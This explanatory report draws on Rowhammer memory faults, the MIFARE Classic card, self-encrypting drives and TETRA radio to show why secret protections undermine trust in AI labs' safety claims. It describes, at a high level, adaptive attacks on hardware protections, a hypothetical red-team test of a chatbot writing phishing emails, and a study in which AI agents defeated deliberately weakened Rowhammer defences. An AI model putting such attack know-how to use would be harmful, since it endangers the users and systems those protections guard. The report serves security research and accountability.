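# What failed secret hardware protections teach about trusting AI labs' safety claims

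## What a safety claim is and why secrecy matters

In the 2010s, leading makers of computer memory, including Samsung and Micron, advertised chips as immune to Rowhammer, a fault in which a program that repeatedly opens one row of memory can corrupt data in neighboring rows. They did not disclose how the protection worked, so even their largest customers had to take their word for it. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci et al., 2020) tested 42 recent memory modules. Every known form of the attack failed on all 42, but new attacks designed to get around the protection succeeded on 13, including modules from all three companies that dominate the market.

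Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, make similar promises. A lab may state that its chatbot will refuse to help with a crime, or that the risk from a new model is acceptably low. It usually gives its reasons in a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, but it keeps much of the basis for such statements private. The memory case therefore raises the question of what a lab must disclose, and to whom it must give access, before outsiders can check whether its statements are true.

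A safety claim is a vendor's or lab's statement that a product resists a stated harm or poses an acceptably low risk. Hardware engineers call the measure behind such a claim a mitigation, and they build it in to stop people from exploiting a known weakness. The counterpart in an AI system is a safeguard, which is meant to prevent misuse of the model or harmful behaviour by the model itself.

### The five pieces of a claim

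In industries where a failure can kill people, engineers write a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and a growing number of researchers want frontier labs to adopt them. Claims about AI aren't always this specific. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists both claims that hold only under stated constraints and outright assertions of safety, which give a tester very little to start from.

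An outsider can check a safety claim only if it specifies the product and version, the harm, the threat model, and the threshold for "safe", and gives the evidence.

Identifying the product and version is harder for an AI model than for a memory chip. A part number is nearly enough for a chip, although makers used one name, Target Row Refresh, for several different mechanisms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed twelve systems through which people report flaws in AI products in *FLARE-AI* (2026), and developers told them how much a single model name can cover. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To repair a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, but most of the reporting systems ask only for the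 model's name or leave the rest to a free-text field. A safety claim that named only "Claude" would leave out the same details.

A claim must also define the harm precisely enough that two people looking at the same result would agree on whether it had happened. This is easy for memory, because a stored zero has either turned into a one or it has not. Whether a chatbot's answer gave real help to a criminal is a matter of judgement, so the lab has to state the rule it used to decide.

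The threat model sets out which attackers the claim covers, what they can do and under what conditions. A lock that keeps out a passer-by may not keep out a locksmith, but if the maker promised only to keep out passers-by, the claim is still true when a locksmith opens it. The threshold is the level at which the maker calls the product safe, such as no failures or fewer than one in a thousand attempts. The evidence is whatever led the maker to conclude that the product meets the threshold. For a test, that means who ran it, what they tried and how often they succeeded.

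A real claim from the memory industry has some of these pieces and lacks others. Micron's *8Gb DDR4 SDRAM* (2015) is a data sheet for a family of memory chips. In its September 2017 revision, a page on "excessive row activation" explains that a chip can open a row only a limited number of times before the neighbouring rows need a refresh. Micron says its own devices protect themselves in the background, so "there is no restriction" on how often a row may be opened, provided the timing specifications hold. The product is clear because the data sheet lists part numbers and revisions. The threshold is also clear because Micron reported "unlimited" under an industry code that also lets a maker report "untested" or a limit of between 200,000 and 700,000 openings.

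Micron gives little detail on the other three pieces. It mentions neighbouring rows that need a refresh but doesn't state the harm, which is corrupted data. Its threat model is just the one condition about timing, and it doesn't mention someone choosing accesses to get around the protection. The page has no test results. A buyer could see exactly what Micron promised but couldn't judge from that page whether it was true. Most of the 42 modules that Frigo and colleagues tested carried the same "unlimited" code.

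To see what each piece contributes, suppose a lab publishes this claim about a chatbot called Heron: "When someone with an ordinary account spends up to an hour trying to make Heron 3.1, as served in our phone app, write a phishing email, fewer than 1 attempt in 100 yields a usable one. Our testers made 5,000 attempts in March, and we attach their instructions and scoring rules." (A phishing email imitates a message from, say, a bank in order to steal a password.) An outsider with a phone could start testing this claim. The table shows the claim with one piece removed at a time.

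| Missing piece | What the lab now claims | Why an outsider cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | "Our chatbot" seldom writes phishing emails | A tester gets one from the web version, and the lab replies that it meant the phone app |
| Harm | Heron 3.1 seldom does anything "unsafe" | The tester does not know which answers count as failures |
| Threat model | Fewer than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, with no word on whose attempts | A tester succeeds after a week of work, and the lab replies that it never meant people so persistent |
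| Threshold | Heron 3.1 "rarely" writes phishing emails | Three successes in 100 attempts neither confirm nor refute "rarely" |
| Evidence | The full claim, with no account of any tests | The tester cannot examine the lab's grounds, must start from nothing, and cannot start at all without access to the app |

The number of attempts in a test matters. If thirty attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10, by a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of attempts to get an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. After five thousand straight failures, the limit falls to about 6 in 10,000. But the rule assumes that future attackers will behave like the testers, and an attacker who has studied the protection will not. Security researchers therefore use adaptive tests, which they design around the particular protection, as well as replaying known attacks.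 In the memory case, adaptive tests exposed weaknesses in 13 modules where known attacks had found none. They found nothing in the other 29, but VUSec, the Amsterdam security group behind much of the work, warned buyers that this did not make those modules safe.

### What a maker can keep secret

"Secrecy" can mean withholding a protection's design, the maker's test results or the product itself, and a company can withhold any one of these without the others.

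Memory makers kept the design of their protections secret. Frigo and colleagues called this security by obscurity, meaning reliance on attackers not knowing how a protection works. A year after their paper, *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (Hassan, Tuğrul and colleagues, 2021) reported that the makers had still not disclosed their designs, so nobody could "properly and openly" evaluate what the protections guaranteed. The makers also withheld details of the chip that were unrelated to the protection. *The Price of Secrecy* (Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, 2022), written at Microsoft from a customer's point of view, explains that they did not reveal which rows of memory are physically next to each other, and that without this information a customer could not build a sound protection of its own around the chip.

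A company can explain its design fully but withhold its test results, or publish a passing result without describing the test, as Micron did with its "unlimited" claim. A lab can also redact a report, removing material before publication. Readers can then see that something is missing, but often can't tell whether it was dangerous or embarrassing.

The memory makers were selling their product, so anyone could buy a module and test it for as long as they liked without asking permission. VUSec describes two years of work, so secrecy about the design made the check slow and expensive but did not prevent it. A frontier lab can restrict access to its product or withhold it entirely. When it sells access to a model that runs on its own computers, a tester sees only the model's answers, and the lab can change the model from one day to the next or close the tester's account. Outsiders cannot test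 a model that a lab keeps for its own staff. People who want to check an AI lab's claim may therefore lack the product as well as the design and the results.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known rule about secret designs, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It comes from the second of six requirements for a military field cipher that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883. The key is a short secret, such as a word, that the correspondents can change whenever they like. For Kerckhoffs, everything else meant the tables, code books and machines.

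Kerckhoffs's reasoning was partly practical, since an army has to give its code books to many people and may lose one in any engagement. His other concern is closer to the subject of this report. He thought French officers trusted weak ciphers partly because authors made extravagant claims for them and partly because nobody in France was doing serious work on breaking them. One Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, he wrote, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry while the official who handled such messages was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer, who was his son, to try to read the dispatch without it. The officer succeeded in a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

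Later cryptographers kept the principle and generalised it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) quotes a blunter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "the enemy knows the system". It contrasts both versions with security by obscurity, and adds that every secret in a security system is a point where the system may break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. A hardware mitigation does badly by that standard if its strength depends on keeping its design secret, because the design is built into the chip and the chip's owner cannot replace it.

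The principle needs some adjustment before it applies to memory chips or AI models, because their protections often have no key. The adjusted version is that a safety claim should hold against an attacker who knows how the protection works. This does not strictly require anyone to publish. A company can design its product on the assumption that attackers know everything about it and still keep the design secret, but outsiders then have only the company's word that it made that assumption.

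### Who does the checking

How far a safety claim can be trusted depends heavily on who runs the tests. The maker sees the design, the results and the product, and can test before release, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

A maker can also invite an outside tester under a confidentiality contract. In the closest arrangement, an embedded evaluator from another organisation works inside a lab with access to material that the public never sees. But the maker decides whom to invite and what to show them, and the contract may give the maker a say in what they publish.

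Uninvited outsiders owe the maker nothing and can publish what they find. But they can test only what the maker sells or releases, and a company may sue or ban them over an unwelcome test. A promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from both is called a safe harbour. The people who tested the 42 memory modules were outsiders in this sense, because no memory maker had chosen them or could stop them from publishing. Most worked at universities in Amsterdam and Zurich, but one worked for the chip company Qualcomm, and Intel contributed some of the money.

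Outsiders who find a fault have to decide whom to tell, and when. In computer security, the finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling the maker first and publishing after an agreed period so that the maker has time to protect its customers. The routes for reporting AI flaws are less settled. Many of the people who look for such flaws and talked to Longpre and colleagues did not know of the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Only three of the twelve reporting systems accept anonymous reports. A flaw may affect several companies' models, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact each company separately.

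The Rowhammer researchers followed the established practice, with help from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. They told the affected companies in November 2019 and kept the paper confidential until 10 March 2020. This was enough time to warn the industry but not to repair the fault. Frigo and colleagues expected effective mitigations to take longer, and VUSec pointed out that nobody can patch it in chips that have already left the factory.

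## Rowhammer: memory chips sold as immune

A computer keeps the data it is working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit, a one or a zero, as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are arranged in rows. To read or change any cell, the computer has to open its whole row, which drains the cells and then restores their charge. Buyers usually buy DRAM chips on modules, small circuit boards that carry several chips and plug into the machine.

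The cells leak charge, so the computer has to recharge every row, typically about 15 times a second. Engineers call this a refresh. Ordinary leakage is slow enough that no cell runs low between refreshes.

Rowhammer can drain memory cells before their next scheduled refresh. Opening and closing a row causes electromagnetic interference, which makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster. If a program opens the same row many times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program has then changed data that it never accessed and may not have had permission to access. According to Frigo and colleagues, researchers had by 2020 used such flips to take over operating systems and phones, and to break out of one customer's share of a cloud server into another's.

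The first large study of the fault, by Kim and colleagues in 2014, found it in about 85 per cent of the modules tested, which belonged to a generation called DDR3. Makers have since packed the cells closer together, and this makes the problem worse. According to figures that Hassan and colleagues collected, the number of openings needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 to about 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4, and to 4,800 in the low-power memory that phones use. (The DDR3 figure comes from a slightly different test, so the comparison is rough.)

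Even the physics of Rowhammer is not settled. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) compared the standard physical models of the fault with measurements from real chips and found that the two disagreed on basic points, such as which direction bits flip and how many times a row must be opened before the first flip. The paper's new simulations fit the measurements better. A maker in the 2010s could hardly have worked out from theory alone that its chips were immune, so any such claim had to rest on tests.

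### What Target Row Refresh is meant to do

The first remedy was to refresh all of memory twice as often. This uses more energy and slows ordinary work, and researchers still flipped bits.

Target Row Refresh (TRR) looks for a row that a program is opening suspiciously often and refreshes only that row's neighbours, ahead of schedule. If it detects the right row in time, the neighbours keep enough charge to hold their data.

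Spotting the hammered row is hard. Keeping a count for every row would take too much extra memory, as VUSec explains, so TRR tracked only a few rows at a time. How well it worked therefore depended on how it picked those rows, and the makers published nothing about that.

### "RowHammer-free"

The makers were much more open about claiming that their chips were immune. Frigo and colleagues trace the claim to a 2014 Samsung investor presentation and Micron's data sheet for DDR4 memory. VUSec writes that makers "proudly sell Rowhammer-free memory".

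Memory makers also made the claim in machine-readable form. Each module has a small read-only chip that tells the computer at startup how to run it. One field uses the code from Micron's data sheet for how often a row may be opened. Of the 42 DDR4 modules that Frigo and colleagues examined, 40 carried the value "unlimited" and two carried "untested". DDR4 cells were weaker than ever, and without the mitigation they fail long before 200,000 openings, the lowest limit in the code, so "unlimited" was a claim about the mitigation.

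Some computers acted on the field. In certain server chips, Intel had built its own version of TRR into the memory controller, the part of a processor that manages traffic to and from memory. One of these servers doubled its refresh rate as a precaution when Frigo and colleagues set the field to "untested", but not when they set it to "unlimited". They found no sign of Intel's mitigation in any consumer computer they tested, and presumed that the industry considered it superfluous once memory makers advertised immunity. If they were right, the memory makers' unchecked claim had led Intel to leave its own protection unused in those computers.

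Large buyers could do little about the memory makers' secrecy. *Stop! Hammer Time*, a University of Michigan and Microsoft paper by Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues, describes the makers' approach as a "blackbox" that exposes little about the mitigations inside. Microsoft buys enormous quantities of memory for its cloud servers, yet its own researchers could see about as little of those mitigations as someone with a single laptop.

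### Modules under test, 2020 to 2025

"Unlimited" is a bold claim, because a single flipped bit disproves it for that module. In the first tests in *TRRespass*, the standard attacks all failed, even with earlier researchers' own test programs, and Frigo and colleagues wrote that this matched the makers' claims. A buyer who saw only these results would have had good reason to be satisfied.

The adaptive tests then flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules. (Some press reports and the text of VUSec's project page give 12, but the table on that page lists 13.) Bits flipped on 11 of the 40 modules marked "unlimited" and on both modules marked "untested".

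In the portion of memory that the team scanned, one module had five corrupted bits and another had more than 190,000. To find out whether an attacker could use such flips, the team took the most and the least affected module from each maker and looked for flips that would support three published attacks. Four of the six modules had such flips. The other two came from a maker whose modules rarely had bits flip.

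These results prove that the claim was false for particular modules. They don't show how much of the memory on sale was affected, because nobody had drawn the 42 modules at random from the market. The tests found flips in 7 of 16 modules from one maker, 4 of 12 from another and 2 of 14 from the third. Frigo and colleagues warned against ranking the makers by these counts, because they had limited time, scanned only part of each module, and might have found flips in the remaining modules with a different search. They also concealed which maker was which. VUSec argued that all three were probably about equally vulnerable and that it would be unfair to penalise one of them, but as a result readers could not look up a particular brand.

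The researchers also ran a simplified version of their test on 13 phones and found bit flips on five, including a Google Pixel 3 and a Samsung Galaxy S10. Phone companies fit memory from different makers in the same model, so a result from one Pixel 3 may not apply to another.

That left 29 modules on which no attack had worked. In 2021, Hassan and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team, thought that nobody could call such modules secure without knowing what the mitigation inside them did. They devised a method, U-TRR, to infer its behaviour from outside the chip, and applied it to 45 DDR4 modules made between 2016 and 2020 by the same three companies. Bits flipped in all 45. In the worst case, 99.9 per cent of the rows in the tested part of a chip had at least one flip.

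This doesn't prove that each of the earlier 29 would have failed, but it removes most of the reason for thinking them immune. The result also weakened a second defence, the error-correcting code (ECC) used in many servers. ECC adds extra bits that let the machine notice and repair corrupted data. Typical versions can correct one error in a group of 64 bits and detect two, but Hassan and colleagues produced up to seven in one group.

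A third project, Blacksmith, appeared in the same year. Researchers from ETH Zurich, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the chip company Qualcomm tested 40 DDR4 devices from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and flipped bits on every one, according to SC Media's *Novel Rowhammer attack bypasses DRAM chip protections*. iTnews' *Researchers defeat 'Rowhammer' attack mitigations* quotes the researchers as saying that the makers' claims "are false and lure you into a false sense of security".

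In two studies from one year, every module tested was vulnerable, which is strong evidence that the DDR4 these companies sold between 2016 and 2020 was not immune. The 42, 45 and 40 modules should not be added together as independent samples, though, because the projects shared people and may have shared modules.

DDR5, the next generation, resisted Rowhammer for longer. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported the first bit flips on a DDR5 device in early 2024, in work mainly on computers with AMD processors. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) credits the makers for this resistance, since the newer mitigations have considerably fewer blind spots than those in DDR4. But the makers had again kept the design secret, and the *Phoenix* team again had to reconstruct it.

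In the Phoenix study, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google tested 15 DDR5 modules that SK Hynix made from 2021 to 2024, and flipped bits on all of them. On an ordinary desktop computer with default settings, they used the flips to gain complete control of the machine, in one case in 109 seconds. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), covers every DDR5 module that SK Hynix produced in those four years, far more than the 15 tested.

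Phoenix was tested on a narrower range of hardware than the DDR4 work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* points out that the team used one processor platform and only SK Hynix's modules. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, reverse engineering one company's mitigations had taken so much work that the researchers did not attempt the others. They warned that nobody should treat DDR5 from Samsung or Micron as protected. The warning is sensible, but Phoenix leaves open whether those companies' modules are vulnerable. Because the mitigations were secret, only SK Hynix's product was scrutinized, and it got the bad headlines while its competitors' designs went unexamined.

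One researcher, Kaveh Razavi, worked on all four projects, so the tests were independent of the makers but not of each other. There is some separate confirmation, since Google, a large buyer of memory, took part in Phoenix, and the makers themselves confirmed the Blacksmith findings.

Rowhammer also threatens the memory on graphics cards. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that such attacks were practical. This matters for AI because many models run on graphics processors, and another group showed the same year that flipping a single bit can change how a neural network behaves. Nvidia advised users to switch on ECC. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company had been giving that advice for about a year by September 2026, when GPUThor, a new attack on its workstation cards, undercut it. Nvidia had less excuse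 than the DDR4 makers for relying on ECC, because researchers had been reporting its limits against Rowhammer in ordinary memory since at least 2019.

### Warnings, responses and repairs

In every case with a known timetable, the researchers told the companies before the public. The makers had about four months' notice of TRRespass. Razavi and his colleagues told them about Blacksmith several months ahead, as eeNews Europe's *Major security vulnerabilities found in DRAM* reports, and withheld any code that would exploit the bit errors. The Phoenix team notified SK Hynix, the processor companies and the big cloud providers in early June 2025, and the vulnerability record appeared on 15 September.

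iTnews reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all confirmed the Blacksmith results. Frigo and colleagues say their own disclosure had set off an industry-wide effort to deal with the problem, but they gave no date by which buyers could expect modules without it.

Responsibility is also hard to assign, because a memory chip works inside a system that other companies build. When the first report of DDR5 bit flips reached AMD in February 2024, its security bulletin described an "industry-wide DRAM issue" and gave the severity as not applicable, while the company was still assessing whether the researchers really had flipped bits on DDR5. AMD had a fair point, since it doesn't make the memory. But the owner of an affected computer can't add a circuit to the memory either, and the processor company is one of the few that can help after the sale.

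A lab can replace the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but a memory maker cannot do the same for chips it has sold. The Phoenix researchers said that because memory in use cannot be updated, it "will remain vulnerable for many years" (The Hacker News, *RowHammer Attack*, 2025).

The remaining option is to change the equipment around the chip. AMD released new start-up firmware for desktop and laptop computers in response to Phoenix. The researchers recommended refreshing memory three times as often, which stopped their attack on the machines they tested but slowed those machines by 8.4 per cent. That slowdown would fall on buyers who had already paid for a module with a built-in mitigation.

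Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, and the sceptics have a case. The vulnerability record for Phoenix lists a proof of concept and no known attacks. Antipov (2026) reported in October that there had been no real incidents but that ordinary users were already feeling the effects of the remedy (*Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, in Russian, "Security at someone else's expense: AMD slowed DDR5 to protect against a hypothetical attack"). Someone who uses a home computer for games may reasonably prefer the speed. A cloud company that runs strangers' programs side by side on one machine has much more to lose, and Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls protection from Rowhammer a requirement for keeping such customers apart. Neither could weigh the risk properly while the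 module was labelled "unlimited".

### What the secrecy cost, and whom it protected

Secrecy did slow attackers down. The TRRespass work took two years, and DDR5 took so much effort to study that the Phoenix team examined only one maker's chips. Google's engineers accept that existing mitigations make an attack more difficult, because the attacker needs a deep understanding of the particular memory system. That difficulty may well deter a criminal who has no laboratory.

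But *The Price of Secrecy*, by Saroiu and colleagues at Microsoft, gives two other reasons why the makers refused to reveal how rows are laid out inside a chip. They feared that competitors would learn from the layout and that customers would use it to argue that one company's chips were better than another's. Neither reason has to do with keeping attackers out, and the second suggests the makers thought buyers might find the information useful.

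Saroiu and colleagues thought both fears were misplaced. Rivals can already recover the layout with equipment costing several thousand dollars. Modules also report other technical details about themselves, and there is no evidence that these determine which brand customers buy. Saroiu and colleagues work for a customer and have an interest in the answer, but their point about cost is easy to check and weakens the makers' case for secrecy.

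Keeping the row layout secret also harms customers in several ways. Without the layout, a memory controller cannot distinguish one heavily used row from two that are both disturbing the row between them. It has to be designed for the worst case and intervene after half as many openings, even when nothing is wrong. Other researchers had proposed a compromise in which the controller would report a suspicious row and the chip would refresh the neighbours itself, so that the layout stayed secret. Saroiu and colleagues showed that an attacker could use those hidden refreshes as a new source of disturbance. They also admitted that disclosure would bring complications. Makers sometimes reroute faulty rows to spare ones, for example, and a controller would have to keep track of these exceptions.

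Secrecy may also delay attackers less than it used to. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues had AI agents attack seven Rowhammer defences, giving them all, part or none of the design in different trials. The agents achieved their goals, such as flipping bits or stalling the memory controller, however much the researchers withheld. The researchers had made all seven defences weaker than they should be, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can beat a sound one. It does suggest that hiding a weak design no longer makes up for the weakness, and the researchers conclude that nobody should count secrecy as a layer of defence.

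Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM’s Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis* finds no indication that memory makers will open up their layouts. However, the industry has changed its approach to the mitigation itself.

### Counting every row in public

JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, had acknowledged in two white papers that mitigations inside the chip could not stop every form of Rowhammer. It has since adopted per-row activation counting (PRAC). In a blog post on PRAC, Chugh dates it to an April 2024 update of the DDR5 standard. Google says it worked with JEDEC and outside researchers to define PRAC.

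PRAC gives every row its own counter, which records how many times the row has been opened, whereas TRR tracks only a few rows and can miss the dangerous one. When a count gets too high, the memory alerts the rest of the system, which pauses ordinary traffic so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. An attacker who knows how PRAC works still cannot hide a row from its counter, so PRAC comes much closer than TRR to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle. The Phoenix researchers expect such counters to stop Rowhammer attacks completely.

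Because the specification is public, anyone can look for faults in it without first spending two years reconstructing it, and people soon did. In *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities*, Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025) found that PRAC and related defences can leak information. Woo, Qu and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar result in *When Mitigations Backfire*. They call PRAC a robust framework, but its alerts delay memory responses, and one program can learn something about another from those delays. Both groups also worked on remedies.

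A leak of this kind is a real flaw, and a serious one for some users, but it differs from TRR's failure because neither group's result depends on the counters missing a row. Outsiders also found the leaks while designers could still do something about them, whereas they found TRR's faults in modules that people had already bought. Both papers came out in the first half of 2025, and that September Google wrote that current DDR5 systems still lacked PRAC and that support would come in "upcoming versions" of DDR5 and in LPDDR6, the next low-power standard.

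A public specification does not guarantee a secure chip. Each company builds the counters inside its memory in its own way, so buyers will still need someone to test whether the product meets the standard. But that tester will at least know what the chip is supposed to do. Owners of machines already in use must still choose between slower memory and a known weakness.

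## Three other secret protections that outsiders broke

Rowhammer is one persistent physical fault in one industry, so it may be a poor guide to secret protections in general. A travel card, a group of computer drives and a radio standard for police and emergency services broaden the evidence. In each case, companies sold a protection without disclosing how it worked, and outsiders found it far weaker than buyers had reason to think, but the causes were quite different.

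### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless smart card, with a chip that exchanges radio signals with a reader in a ticket gate or beside a door. Philips, whose chip business later became NXP, launched it in 1994. In a conference talk on the card, Nohl, Starbug and Plötz (2007) quoted Philips as promising "approved authentication" and "advanced security levels". Authentication means that the card and the reader each prove they hold the same secret key before the card allows access to its memory.

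The card did this with CRYPTO1, a cipher (a method of scrambling data) that NXP treated as a trade secret. Buyers could find out that the key was 48 bits long, which was short even for the 1990s. By 1996, cryptographers were strongly advising against 56-bit keys. Secrecy made up for some of the weakness. Meijer and Verdult (2015), in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, estimated that trying every key on a real card would take more than 44,000 years, but anyone who knew the cipher could test keys on a computer instead. Nohl and colleagues thought that a $100 device would need about a week.

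*Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cites NXP figures that put about 200 million of these cards in use, or 85 per cent of the market for contactless smart cards. London's Oyster card and the new Dutch travel card, the OV-chipkaart, used the chip. So did door locks in ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations.

For 13 years nobody outside the company seems to have published a review of it. In December 2007, Nohl and colleagues announced in Berlin that they had reconstructed the cipher, but they withheld some details. They thought the card might be good enough for very small payments but was too weak for doors, cars or credit cards. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen built on their work and cloned a working access card in March 2008. By October, when Garcia and colleagues published the details, the group could recover a secret key in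 less than a second on ordinary hardware.

According to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), the group told the Dutch government first, on 7 March, because the flaw might affect national security. It told NXP two days later. The October paper came out after NXP failed to get a court to stop it.

NXP had at first played the problem down. Evertiq reported that after the Berlin talk, the company saw no need to change the encryption and left customers to decide whether to keep relying on the card. Executives also described the Classic as a lower-end product that NXP had never designed to protect cars, bank accounts or passports, according to The Register's *Microscope-wielding boffins crack Tube smartcard* (2008). That may well be true, but NXP stressed this limit after the break, and a buyer could hardly have guessed it from the words "advanced security levels".

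A vice president of NXP also pointed to a report by TNO, a Dutch research institute, which had concluded that an attack would be expensive and take hours for each card. Ten days after the report came out, the Nijmegen group cloned its card without expensive equipment. The Dutch transport ministry had the report checked. Royal Holloway, University of London's *Counter Expertise Review of the TNO Security Analysis of the Dutch OV-chipkaart* (2008) accepted TNO's general method but found that TNO had relied too much on current technology to predict future attacks. The reviewers wanted a new card that did not depend on a secret algorithm.

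TNO was more accurate about crime. It had judged that faking travel cards would not be profitable for criminals, and by early 2014 the Dutch system was blocking only a few dozen manipulated cards a day. Fraud was well below its level under paper tickets, partly because of the new entry gates.

Replacing the cards took much longer than breaking them. In March 2008 NXP announced a successor, MIFARE Plus, that could use AES, the public cipher that the US government had standardised. But switching to AES required new readers as well as new cards, so many makers and system builders kept CRYPTO1 and repaired only the flaws around it. Meijer and Verdult broke these "hardened" cards in 2015, in about five minutes on a laptop. That October, 21 years after the launch, NXP's *Security Statement on Crypto1 Implementations* (2015) advised customers not to design the Classic into any security-relevant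 application.

### Self-encrypting drives

A solid-state drive stores a computer's files on memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. A self-encrypting drive scrambles everything it stores and is supposed to unscramble it only for someone with the password, so that a thief who takes a switched-off laptop can't read the files.

Makers commonly advertised strong encryption such as AES-256 (AES with a 256-bit key). Anyone can study AES, so they kept less secret than NXP had. But Meijer and van Gastel report in *Self-encrypting deception* that makers typically did not explain how the drive used the cipher or managed the key. For drives that followed an older password standard, they did not even say whether the password played any part in the encryption.

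Many people relied on these drives' encryption without knowing it. Windows has its own disk encryption, BitLocker, which can encrypt files in software. But if a drive reported that it could encrypt, BitLocker by default turned off its own encryption and relied on the drive's. As with the "unlimited" code on memory modules, another company's product gave up a protection because of what the hardware reported. People who turned on BitLocker had chosen to trust Microsoft, but their files on these drives depended on undisclosed software written by the drive's maker.

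Meijer and van Gastel examined solid-state drives that three companies made between 2014 and 2018. On many models they could recover all the data without the password, in some cases because the key to the data did not depend on the password. The three companies made about 60 per cent of the solid-state drives sold in those years, but the share of drives with a flaw may be quite different. Meijer and van Gastel don't clearly separate the two figures in their abstract.

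They put much of the blame on the industry's standards. The older one described a simple password lock and was never meant for encryption. The newer one, TCG Opal, requires encryption, many passwords and separately locked areas on one drive, but gives no guidance on managing the keys. Makers had no reference version to copy, so each company had to solve a hard problem by itself, and nobody outside could point out its mistakes.

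The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre put the researchers in touch with the makers, most of whom heard in early 2018. The findings became public on 5 November. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Issues Security Advisory on Solid-State Drive Hardware Encryption* (2018) describes the advisory Microsoft issued a day later to show customers how to make BitLocker do its own encryption. Crucial released fixes for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung fixed its portable drives but advised owners of its EVO models to use software encryption instead of the hardware encryption they had paid for.

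Users of these drives were luckier than owners of vulnerable memory, because Windows could encrypt the data itself and Microsoft could switch back to that with a change of settings. Tenable's *18.10.9.1.10 Ensure 'Configure use of hardware-based encryption for fixed data drives'*, a security checklist entry, recommends that Windows not leave encryption to the drive and notes that this is now the default.

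### TETRA radio

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a standard for the two-way radios of police forces, ambulance crews, prisons and armies. Operators of pipelines and electricity networks also use it to control equipment remotely. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995, and users in more than 100 countries have adopted it.

ETSI published the TETRA standard but kept its ciphers secret. It showed them only to radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement, according to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. The four original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, each took an 80-bit key. According to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*, ETSI reserved TEA2 for police, military and emergency users in Europe and offered TEA3 to the same kinds of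 users elsewhere. Commercial customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, could use only TEA1 or the little-used TEA4.

Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security consultancy, found that nobody had done in-depth public research on TETRA's security in more than 20 years, and blamed the secrecy. Neither ETSI nor the radio makers had opened the ciphers to outside checks. Midnight Blue recovered them with a grant from NLnet, a non-profit foundation distributing European Commission money.

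In 2023 the firm published five vulnerabilities. NLnet (2023) explained that together they allowed an attacker to decrypt traffic as it was sent, insert false messages and identify users. The most striking one was in TEA1, which takes an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits internally, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA Encryption Algorithm*. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so losing 48 bits makes the search about 280 trillion times shorter, from about 1.2 × 10²⁴ keys to about 4.3 billion.

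The key was shortened deliberately, and Midnight Blue called it a backdoor. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reported that ETSI rejected the word and pointed to the export-control rules under which it had designed the cipher. ETSI has a fair point about the law, since governments did restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. But whatever the reason, a power company whose radios took an 80-bit key got only 32 bits of protection. Export rules might explain why the cipher was weak, but they don't explain why the people relying on it couldn't find out how weak it was.

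Midnight Blue spent a year and a half telling affected organisations and sharing ways to limit the damage, much longer than the memory makers had before TRRespass. In October 2023, ETSI's TETRA committee reached full consensus to publish the ciphers, according to Wolf (2023), in *ETSI Releases TETRA Algorithms to the Public Domain*. The decision covered all seven, including three that ETSI had introduced only in 2022 and had also kept secret at first. ETSI (2023) described secrecy as common practice in the early 1990s and argued that public scrutiny lets people find and deal with flaws before a cipher is in wide use. Kerckhoffs had made a similar case for openness 140 years earlier.

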